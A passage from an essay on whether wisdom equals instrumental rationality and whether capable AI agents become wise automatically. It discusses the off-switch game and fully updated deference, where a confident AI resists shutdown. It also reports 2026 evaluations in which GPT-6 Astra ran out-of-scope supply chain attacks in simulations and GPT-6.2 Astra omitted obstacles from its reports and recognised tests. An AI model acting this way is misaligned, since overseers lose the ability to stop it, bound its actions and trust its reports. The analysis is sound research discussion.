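V is the original estimate, m is the average true value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The larger the errors, the closer the corrected estimate is to the average.

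In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal imagines an evaluator comparing charitable projects whose true effects average 0 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose one project has an estimate of 150 lives and a typical error of 50, and another has an estimate of 200 and a typical error of 200. Correcting for these errors gives estimates of 120 and 40. The second project looked better only because its estimate was more uncertain, and a maximiser that made the correction would choose the first.

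This correction is a formal version of a habit Ruthenis attributes to wise people, predicting how well conclusions of a certain kind turn out. It adds nothing to instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, because the uncorrected estimates were inaccurate once the evaluator had selected the highest. But the correction is only as accurate as the prior beliefs it uses, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that recommends the method, ask where those beliefs should come from. If the evaluator thought that true effects varied by 1,000 lives instead of 100, her corrected estimates would be about 150 and 192, and she would choose the second project.

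### When several people can act alone

The same kind of error can mislead a group whose members all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known. Because any one of them could publish, the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic member.

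Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and each scientist's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist working alone would wrongly think publishing worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With five scientists, the chance that at least one of them thinks so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin. Many other people could have released rabbits in Australia before him and had not, but in 1859 he released a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm.

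A maximiser can correct for this without talking to anyone. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so she should ask what the discovery is probably worth in that case. If everyone else has looked at it and kept quiet, her own estimate is probably too high. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a single agent should act if its estimate is above 0, but two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1.

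The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out a complication. If every scientist reasons that the others' silence is bad news, they will all stay silent whatever they think, and then their silence is not news at all. The post's solution is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so with a certain probability. Take fifteen scientists who each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time, with the paper as likely to be good as bad and equal amounts at stake. Each one who favours publishing should then publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. The post's formulas give these results:

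| How the fifteen scientists decide | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a good paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgement | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting removes nearly all of the danger here, compared with more than half for individual rationality. A maximiser that cares about the common good should therefore want a vote, and it will usually want to obey the result because fourteen other opinions are strong evidence.

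Bostrom and colleagues also make a stronger recommendation for people who can't do these calculations, which is to "comply in action, defy in thought" when they still think the group is wrong. They show that even a rule letting only the tallest person decide would cure the group's bias towards acting, although they don't expect anyone to adopt it. For a bounded agent, following such a rule can be the best available means to the common good. But when she has considered the vote and still expects more good from publishing, she can maximise expected utility only by breaking the rule. If she obeys it for its own sake, she has accepted a norm of restraint that does not follow from maximising expected utility.

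The rule can also prevent good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful unilateral acts better than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that the vote should perhaps have included people outside the government.

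None of this reasoning restrains an agent whose ends differ from everyone else's. The scientists learn from one another's reluctance because they are all estimating the same thing. If every person on Earth objects to a paperclip maximiser's plan, it learns only that people dislike the plan, which is not evidence that the plan would produce fewer paperclips.

### Deferring to someone who knows

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to design an agent that would treat people's objections as evidence. In their model, a robot aims to satisfy one person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off.

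Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good, she will allow it only when it is, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone because she has information it lacks, even though it has no fear of her and no rule about obedience.

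Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never loses by deferring to a human who chooses rationally, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. But the gain is small when the robot is nearly sure, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time.

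| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who knows | Defer to someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

On these figures, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the human would be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the more general point that whether an agent defers depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. Sometimes an agent should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show him a big red off switch.

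Neth adds that the robot may misunderstand the answer. He imagines an assistant called Rob who is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has 40.5. Because the difference is so small, a modest chance of mishearing "no" as "yes", or the reverse, would make Rob book without asking. He would also do so if the interruption reduced Alice's utility by more than 0.5.

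### Fully updated deference

The robot is willing to defer because it is uncertain about what people want, and it has good reason to reduce that uncertainty. It can watch what people choose, read what they write and ask them questions. Eventually it will have learned as much as it expects to learn. At that point, a person reaching for the off switch gives it no new information, and it should carry on if it thinks that is best. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

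The problem can also arise before the robot has finished learning. If it expects to understand people's wishes much better next year and to serve them well from then on, it has a reason to avoid being switched off this year. Leaving it permanently unsure does not help much, because a robot that believes no evidence could resolve its doubts will weigh the remaining possibilities by their probabilities and maximise the average, which is another fixed goal.

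Defenders of the approach answer that a robot which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, any more than an excellent doctor needs a supervisor to overrule her. This is a fair reply if the robot learns correctly. But if its designers made a mistake in how it interprets behaviour, so that it takes people's bad habits for their deepest wishes, it will become confident of the wrong answer and misinterpret people's protests in the same way. It would then see no reason to stop, even though a human who could see the mistake would want it to.

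A wise person in the robot's position might recognise that, even after considering everything, they are still the sort of agent that could have got this wrong. A maximiser can reason like this if its world model includes the possibility that its way of learning is faulty and that people can tell. It would then treat a person reaching to stop it as evidence of a fault. But its designers or its own experience would have to put that possibility into the model and give it enough weight. If the robot were certain that its way of learning was sound, only a separate rule in favour of stopping when told would restrain it.

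Likewise, the woman who was unsure whether she cared more about achievement or friendship loses her reason to take the six-month posting once she feels sure, even if she is wrong.

### Possibilities missing from the model

An expected utility calculation starts from a list of what might happen. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave one of the standard arguments for maximising expected utility, but he did not think anyone could apply the theory to a whole life at once. That would mean considering every policy a person could follow from now on under every possible state of the world. Savage called this ridiculous and thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified decisions that leave most things out.

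The landowner's small world contains only two outcomes, a safe result and a flood. Suppose the wetland also filters the local drinking water, but nobody knows this. Her survey won't reveal it, because it measures only flood risk. Waiting might still help, because somebody could notice the connection during the year, but she can't include this benefit in her expected utility calculation without some idea of what she might discover.

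Johnson and colleagues say that problems like this call for wisdom. They argue that simple rules of thumb can do better than an elaborate analysis in unfamiliar conditions, because an analysis fitted closely to limited past data will fit the noise as well as the patterns. If that is right, an instrumentally rational agent should use the simple rules. But it would still need some evidence that they work in situations like the present one, and such evidence is scarcest when the situation is least familiar.

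A decision theorist can repair the model by adding an entry for "something I have not thought of". Suppose the landowner gives this a 5 per cent chance. If she values it at −1,000, draining now is worth 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −38.6, so she should leave the wetland alone. If she values it at +1,000, draining now is worth 61.4, which is more than even the original value of waiting, 54. Whether she should drain the wetland therefore depends on the value she gives this entry, which she can hardly estimate.

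She may have evidence about it. Perhaps people who drained wetlands have had more bad surprises than good ones, since a landscape that has supported a town for centuries does many useful things that nobody recorded. If she uses this record to choose the number, her caution is ordinary instrumental reasoning from the outside view. But if she has no such record and holds back only because she may have missed something, she is following an additional norm.

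The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that an agent who discovers a new possibility should keep its old probabilities in the same proportions. If the landowner learns about the drinking water and gives that danger a 10 per cent chance, her 60 and 40 per cent become 54 and 36. This is a sensible way to revise beliefs after a surprise, but it doesn't cover how cautious to be beforehand.

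### Unknown probabilities

Sometimes an agent can list what might happen but has no good basis for assigning probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. These people seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

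In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. The agent works out each action's expected utility under every probability it takes seriously, and judges the action by the lowest result. It therefore prefers betting on red, which is worth $33 whatever the mixture, to betting on black, which might be worth nothing. If the landowner knew only that the chance of a safe result was between 40 and 80 per cent, she would judge draining now by the 40 per cent figure. That gives 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 120 = −32, while waiting for the survey gives at least 0.4 × 90 = 36.

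Neth notes that this can lead an agent to avoid learning, though it looks like wise caution. Suppose a woman can pay 40 for a ticket that wins 100 if a fair coin lands heads. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so she should buy it. Before she does, a friend who has seen how the coin landed, and has drawn a ball from a bag of black and white balls in unknown proportions, offers to tell her truthfully whether the two results "match", meaning heads with black or tails with white.

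If he says they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is black, and if he says they do not, it landed heads exactly when the ball is white. She has no idea how likely either colour is, so whatever he says, the chance of heads goes from 50 per cent to anything between 0 and 100. If she updates each probability in the usual way and judges the ticket by the lowest result, it is now worth −40 and she will refuse it. She can foresee this before he speaks, so she would pay up to 10 to stop him from telling her. Under Good's theorem, a maximiser with a single probability for black would never pay to avoid hearing him.

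Orthodox decision theorists offer a simpler solution, in which the agent chooses one set of probabilities, however rough, and maximises expected utility. With no reason to expect more black balls than yellow, the agent would assign red and black the same probability and be indifferent between betting on either. Someone who suspected that the organiser had rigged the urn could reasonably prefer red, but that preference would come from a belief about the organiser.

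Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is instrumental rationality under the definition this dispute began with, since it is a rule for choosing means in the light of one's ends and beliefs. But two agents with the same ends and evidence could give different weight to the lowest result, and we can't tell from the lean account which of them is wiser. The same question arises for the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to its worst outcomes even when it knows the probabilities. A defender of the identity claim who welcomes this kind of caution is adding something to expected utility, and should explain what makes one degree of caution better than another.

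### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Maximising expected utility can also require the opposite of restraint. Suppose a stranger asks a woman for £10, which is worth 10 units of utility to her, and promises her something worth 10¹⁵ units in return. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying is 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 units, which is more than the 10 she would give up, so paying maximises her expected utility. If she becomes more suspicious, he can promise more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people would think it foolish to hand over the money.

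One repair is for her to grow more doubtful faster than he raises the offer. Stories that promise a thousand times as much may be more than a thousand times less likely to be true, partly because a liar can name a large figure as easily as a small one. This resembles the correction for the optimizer's curse, since a fantastic estimate with almost no evidence behind it should shrink almost to zero. Because the repair concerns accurate belief, it fits the lean account easily. But it works only if the evidence supports such low probabilities, and it may not do so for every vast payoff a person might consider.

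She could instead have a utility function with an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units to her, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a billionth of a unit, so she keeps her £10. A utility function with such a limit seems to describe accurately what many people want, and for them the fix is again instrumental.

A third repair is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This is a separate norm, because the agent must disregard something it believes and cares about. It also goes wrong when small risks accumulate. A delivery company can make two million trips in a year. If each trip has a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone, the company would ignore the risk on every trip, even though the chance of at least one death over the year is 63 per cent. The company could avoid this mistake by considering all its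 trips together, but then what it should do under the rule depends on how it groups its decisions.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that any rule that avoids these difficulties has some other drawback. Suppose an agent starts with a guaranteed prize of 10 and is offered a series of exchanges. Each makes the prize ten times larger and reduces the chance of winning it by 1 per cent of its previous value. Any one exchange seems well worth making, but after a thousand of them the agent has about one chance in 23,000 of winning an enormous prize and otherwise gets nothing. To avoid ending up there, the agent must either refuse a tenfold larger prize at some point for the sake of a slightly better chance, or prefer each gamble to the one before it yet prefer the first to the last.

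An agent whose utility has an upper limit will eventually stop making exchanges, because a prize ten times larger will be worth hardly any more to it. A paperclip maximiser that values every additional paperclip equally has no such limit, so it would make all thousand exchanges unless someone gave it a different goal.

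## Whether capable agents become wise automatically

A paperclip maximiser could plan superbly and still stake everything on a 1 in 23,000 chance. But engineers might never build such an agent, so the fact that it could exist does not show whether the agents they do build will grow wiser as they grow more capable. Ruthenis expects any agent that plans far ahead to want wisdom, because almost any goal is easier to reach with it. Other people expect capability to improve an agent's goals as well. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes and rejects an unspoken assumption that a better-performing AI system would also be more moral.

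### Chang's four arguments

Chang argues most directly against the claim that capable agents become wise automatically. He grants that smarter systems, on average, take better account of the long run and the people affected. But he thinks wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", and proposes a separate layer of control that examines an objective before the system pursues it. The layer would check how far ahead the objective counts consequences, whose interests it includes, and which losses would be irreversible. He gives four arguments for keeping wisdom and intelligence separate.

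He begins by distinguishing between accepting a goal and questioning it. However hard an intelligent system pursues the goal of maximising paperclips, the pursuit never gives it the authority to ask whether paperclips are worth making. That is true of a final end the system holds with certainty, but not of an instruction. Suppose a coding agent wants whatever its owner wants, and she tells it to clean up a repository. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she wants the old tests deleted. Deleting them is worth 5 to her if she does and −40 if she does not, so the expected value is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 40 = −35.5. The agent should leave the tests alone or ask her. Questioning the instruction helps it serve its end, as it does for the robot in the off-switch game. Only final ends are exempt from this kind of questioning, and a defender of the identity claim never said that a wise agent must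 question those.

Chang next appeals to the orthogonality thesis. He reasons that if intelligence implied wisdom, a superintelligent system with a corrupt objective would be a contradiction in terms, which it is not. This assumes that nothing wise could have a corrupt objective. Someone who would call an efficient paperclip maximiser wise does not share that assumption, so the argument gives them no reason to reconsider.

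The appeal to orthogonality has a second weakness: the thesis concerns only what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is not too complex to use. He argues, among other things, that if any human being has ever had a certain goal, however strange, engineers who could build a human-level AI could presumably build one with that goal, though he does not claim that they would. Real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and for them he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this bare possibility to the conclusion that hostile AI is likely. If 999 of every 1,000 capable agents became wise without anyone aiming at it,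 the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but most people would consider the claim that capable agents become wise automatically largely correct.

Chang's third argument is that wisdom and intelligence can each occur without the other. A man with persistent back pain takes a pill that relieves it, but the injury causing the pain gets worse. Chang calls this effective but unwise. A defender of the lean account would say that the man calculated badly. Suppose the relief is worth 5 and seeing a doctor is worth −3. There is a 10 per cent chance of an injury, which is worth −100 if he ignores it or −20 if a doctor finds it now. The pill alone has an expected value of 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, while the pill and the doctor together have an expected value of 5 − 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0. An expected utility maximiser with these beliefs would see the doctor.

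Chang cites Odysseus as an example of wisdom without intelligence. Odysseus has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens, and the ropes then keep him safe without any further thought. But he chose the ropes by predicting his own behaviour, which is what wisdom requires on the lean account. A fool tied up by somebody else would have been just as safe but no wiser. The example still supports Chang's practical proposal, since designers can restrain a system whose judgement they distrust.

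Finally, Chang observes that language models are far more capable than those of three years ago, yet they still flatter users, invent facts and use tools unsafely. This argument bears most directly on the claim that capable agents become wise automatically, but he cites earlier studies of such failures without measuring how their frequency has changed. Suppose an older system fails at 20 per cent of the 50 tasks people trust it with, and a newer one at 2 per cent of 1,000 tasks. The newer system fails 20 times instead of 10, so the number of failures has doubled although the rate has fallen by 90 per cent. A falling rate would be some evidence for the claim. Chang says that his paper contains no empirical validation and leaves that to later work.

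### Whether intelligence brings good ends

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognize that its goal was bad. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. Their prediction that such machines will escape human control refers to general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities in a much stronger form. But when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Human beings can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a machine that surpassed us in virtually every domain should be able to do so too.

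Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence alone could make a machine dangerous. They imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of superintelligent machines suppose that such a program might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. To have these thoughts, it must think about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who may see that losing a battle will help to win the war.

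The general who gives up a battle to win the war is an awkward example for people who think capable agents become wise automatically, because she changes her means but keeps her end. They would need a general who asks whether the war is worth winning, and it is much less obvious that an excellent strategist must ask that.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but, like Bostrom, expects it to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. He also disputes that more intelligence should make every moral claim easier to accept. Greater intelligence doesn't make a person more likely to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go program takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins", then "keeping a promise is better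 than breaking it, other things being equal" is false in its terms, and its intelligence helps it reject the claim.

Häggström adds that people's readiness to try out new goals may come from confusion about what they want. He thinks the human who comes closest to a maximiser's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for his next dose. Very few people would call the addict wise, even if he stole efficiently and knew exactly what he was doing. The reply also depends on "better" having no meaning independent of the agent's goal, and Häggström concedes that moral realism leaves some of this unsettled.

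Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* does not rely on such an assumption. Dung allows that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner ever. It could write excellent ethics papers and still have no desire to act on their conclusions. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but it need not be independent of moral understanding. In his short summary of the paper, Dung likewise expects that such a machine would usually keep its existing goal.

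Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without being at least somewhat moved to avoid it. If there are also moral facts that a superintelligence would know, it seems that those facts would have to move it. Dung replies that this view defines what counts as a sincere moral judgement and does not predict that reasoning will produce a motive. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would say that it had not really made a moral judgement, so their view gives little reassurance about how a machine would act. Relatively few specialists in metaethics seem to hold both premises. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of them leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards this view of moral judgement. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both, and the share would be lower if, as Dung thinks, realists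 are less likely than others to hold the second.

A looser argument comes from history. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see moral truths. But many scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and had lost their posts, so they did not need unusual insight to oppose the regime. Armstrong lists eminent scientists whose conduct ranged from humanitarian to atrocious. Neither set of examples is a representative sample, and even a real correlation between intelligence and morality among people might come from the schooling and company that clever people tend to have.

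Dung finds more direct support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a score chosen by its developers. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any score, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether this holds for systems with much broader abilities. Perhaps nobody could train a system to handle the full variety of real-world tasks by rewarding it only for something as simple as making paperclips. If only a rich set of goals can produce general competence, there would be some limit on the goals a capable system could have, though many bad goals might still be possible.

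### The Superwisdom Thesis

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, goes much further than Müller and Cannon and argues that superintelligence will necessarily be wise and benevolent. Its central idea is that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, since a system can improve itself only if it can recognise an improvement. The essay treats recognising elegance in a proof, efficiency in a honeycomb and goodness in an action as one ability. Any mind with enough of this ability, it argues, would discover the same objective values and would then preserve human beings because they are part of a complex system that took billions of years to develop.

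The step from efficiency to value is the weak one. Hexagonal cells enclose a given area with less wall than squares or triangles. (The essay puts the saving over squares at 15 per cent, but for cells of equal area it is about 7 per cent.) That makes hexagons better for someone who wants to save wax. A carpenter who wants shelves that fit into corners should use rectangles, and a paperclip maximiser might use hexagons to store its paperclips. All three recognise the same geometry, but it doesn't change their ends.

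The essay tries to close the gap by defining objective value as whatever creates or sustains complex systems whose parts work well together. On that definition, turning the living world into computers destroys value. But a maximiser could agree that a coral reef meets the definition without caring whether the reef survives.

The essay claims, more plausibly, that language models can detect elegance and moral differences without explicit training. People's writing is full of such judgements, so a model that learns to predict that writing has to learn a good deal about them. This gives some support to a modest version of the automatic claim, that capable systems pick up human standards because they learn from humans. That version would not apply to every capable mind, and it leaves open Dung's question of whether a system that knows the standards will act on them. The essay also advises developers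 to stop imposing constraints because, it argues, constraints delay wisdom. If that argument is wrong, developers who followed the advice would have removed the constraints that let them find out safely.

### Quick results and slow results

Even if wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, capable agents may fail to acquire it. Agents improve fastest at tasks where they soon find out whether they have succeeded, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Much of what people call wisdom concerns choices whose results arrive years later, include rare disasters, or leave people arguing about whether the choice was good.

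The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied the successful intuitions of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions when their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they get plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders often work in these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead mostly do not, though they may feel just as confident.

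Delay matters because it limits how many results an agent can see. Suppose an agent wants to know which of two habits works more often. Roughly, to tell success rates of p₁ and p₂ apart, so that the gap is twice its standard error, it must try each habit this many times:

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one habit works 60 per cent of the time and another works 50 per cent, the agent needs 196 tries of each, or 392 in all, to tell which is better. If it gets a result every minute, that takes about six and a half hours. If it gets one a month, it takes nearly 33 years, and by then which habit is better may have changed.

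Rare disasters are even harder to learn about from experience. Suppose that each time an agent follows a habit, it usually gains 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected value is 0.999 − 5, or about −4 per use, so a well-informed agent would give the habit up. But after 693 uses, an agent has an even chance of having seen only gains. If it had, and it learned only from its own results, it would be more attached to the habit than when it started.

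People can agree on everything that followed from a decision and still disagree about whether it was wise. Suppose a man gives up a good job to nurse his father, and ten years later his sister thinks he did right while his wife thinks he wasted his best years. More cases like his would not produce a score that both would accept, so somebody would have to decide whose score to use before an agent could learn from it. A developer might use the rating that a user gives right after reading the advice. This rating is quick and easy to collect, but it rewards telling the user what he hopes to hear. Chang, too, blames flattery in language models on feedback that rewards agreement.

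The philosopher Matt Stichter argues in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018) that moral virtues are skills, which people acquire like other skills, through practice aimed at correcting their mistakes. If he is right, a person needs some way of noticing moral mistakes. Someone who makes a tactless remark may notice the mistake from a friend's hurt expression, but an official can't learn this way that her policy will harm people who are not yet born.

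A capable agent could overcome some of these problems. It could read histories, medical records and biographies to learn from millions of slow results that other people lived through. It could also notice when it lacks data and collect more, as a commenter on Basin's essay suggested. This seems a good answer for late results but only a partial one for rare disasters, because people record memorable failures more carefully than disasters that somebody quietly prevented. It does not help much with disputed results, because the records contain the same disputes.

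A result from December 2026 shows how fast capability can grow when success is easy to verify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents the single goal of taking administrative control of part of a simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Successful runs typically took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections. It was always clear whether a run had succeeded, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent gave a family good advice.

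### Evidence from people

In people, intelligence seems to protect against some errors of judgement but not others. *On the Failure of Cognitive Ability to Predict Myside and One-Sided Thinking Biases* (2008), by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, reports three experiments, with more than 1,200 participants, on myside bias, the tendency to judge an argument more favourably because it supports one's own opinion. Participants showed plenty of this bias, and those with greater cognitive ability showed no less of it. In related work, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 per cent favoured an American ban when the car was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford.

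The participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general public, which tends to hide correlations. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that a cleverer person will automatically reason more fairly about her own views. Every account of wisdom includes more than fairness towards opposing arguments.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested a wider range of skills in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007). They gave 360 adults seven kinds of task, including tests of whether people judged their own knowledge accurately and whether they could abandon a failing plan after spending money on it. They also asked about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer of these outcomes, with a correlation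 of about 0.3. They also tended to score higher on cognitive tests, but the link between task scores and outcomes remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background.

A correlation of 0.3 means decision competence accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so luck and circumstances may explain much of the rest. The participants also reported their own misfortunes. Still, the study suggests that how well people decide is partly distinct from how well they do on intelligence tests, and that the difference matters in their lives.

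For *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked about 240 American adults to discuss conflicts between people and between groups. They rated how wisely participants reasoned, based on whether they recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other points of view and looked for compromise. Those who reasoned more wisely tended to be more satisfied with their lives, have better relationships and live longer. Intelligence had no such association with well-being. The associations with wise reasoning were modest, and the study does not show that it made anyone happier, because a happy life might make people more generous in discussing conflicts.

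A newer review, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* by Mengxi Dong and colleagues (2023), combined the results of many such studies. Researchers measure wisdom either by asking people to describe themselves or by having raters judge their reasoning. Both measures correlated with openness to experience and well-being, but at most one correlated with intelligence. These studies depend on each researcher's view of what wisdom is. Someone who thinks wise people often refuse to compromise would rate the same interviews differently.

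These studies don't refute the identity claim, which is about rationality, not test scores. A person who scores highly but dismisses good arguments against her own opinions has an inaccurate world model, so the lean account also implies that she is unwise. Refuting the claim would require people who are equally good at forming beliefs and pursuing their ends but differ in wisdom, and none of the studies looked for such people.

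The studies are evidence against the claim that capable agents become wise automatically, if "capability" means what the tests measure. They are weaker evidence about agents whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

### AI agents in 2026

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises AISI's September 2026 report on how the model behaved in simulated security work before its public release. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. No real systems were involved, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved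 differently because it saw signs that the setting was simulated.

These figures look like strong evidence against the claim that capable agents become wise automatically, since the newest of the three models behaved worst. But OpenAI's own tests are evidence for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket quotes another OpenAI result in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

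| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% of the time | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | The baseline | About half as many |

Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model might behave better than its predecessor in most of its work and worse in one unusual setting. AISI's figure is for completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect a greater ability to finish an attack rather than a greater willingness to attempt one. Conduct in an unfamiliar situation with a tempting shortcut is also better evidence about a model's wisdom than good conduct in ordinary coding tasks.

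OpenAI later held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The new model's skill at breaking into networks had improved a good deal in a short time, but it seems to have become less candid. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it.

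Better behaviour would not have clearly supported the automatic claim either, because developers deliberately train for it. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvements to changes in its training data and how it graded the model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character it is trying to give them. The company wants Claude to be good and wise, and generally prefers cultivating judgement to relying on strict rules. It also wants Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without realising it. If a future Claude model behaves wisely, Anthropic's training may be the reason. A fair test would compare models of increasing capability whose developers had not trained them to behave wisely, but few developers would want to release such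 models.

### Whose ends define success

An observer who counts an out-of-scope attack as a failure of wisdom has to say whose ends the agent should have served. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, and an agent has a 40 per cent chance of finishing if it stays within scope and a 70 per cent chance if it attacks outsiders. An agent that minds harming outsiders counts that harm as −50. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for agents with different ends or beliefs.

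| What the agent wants and believes | Stay within scope | Attack outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| It wants only to finish the task | 4 | 7 |
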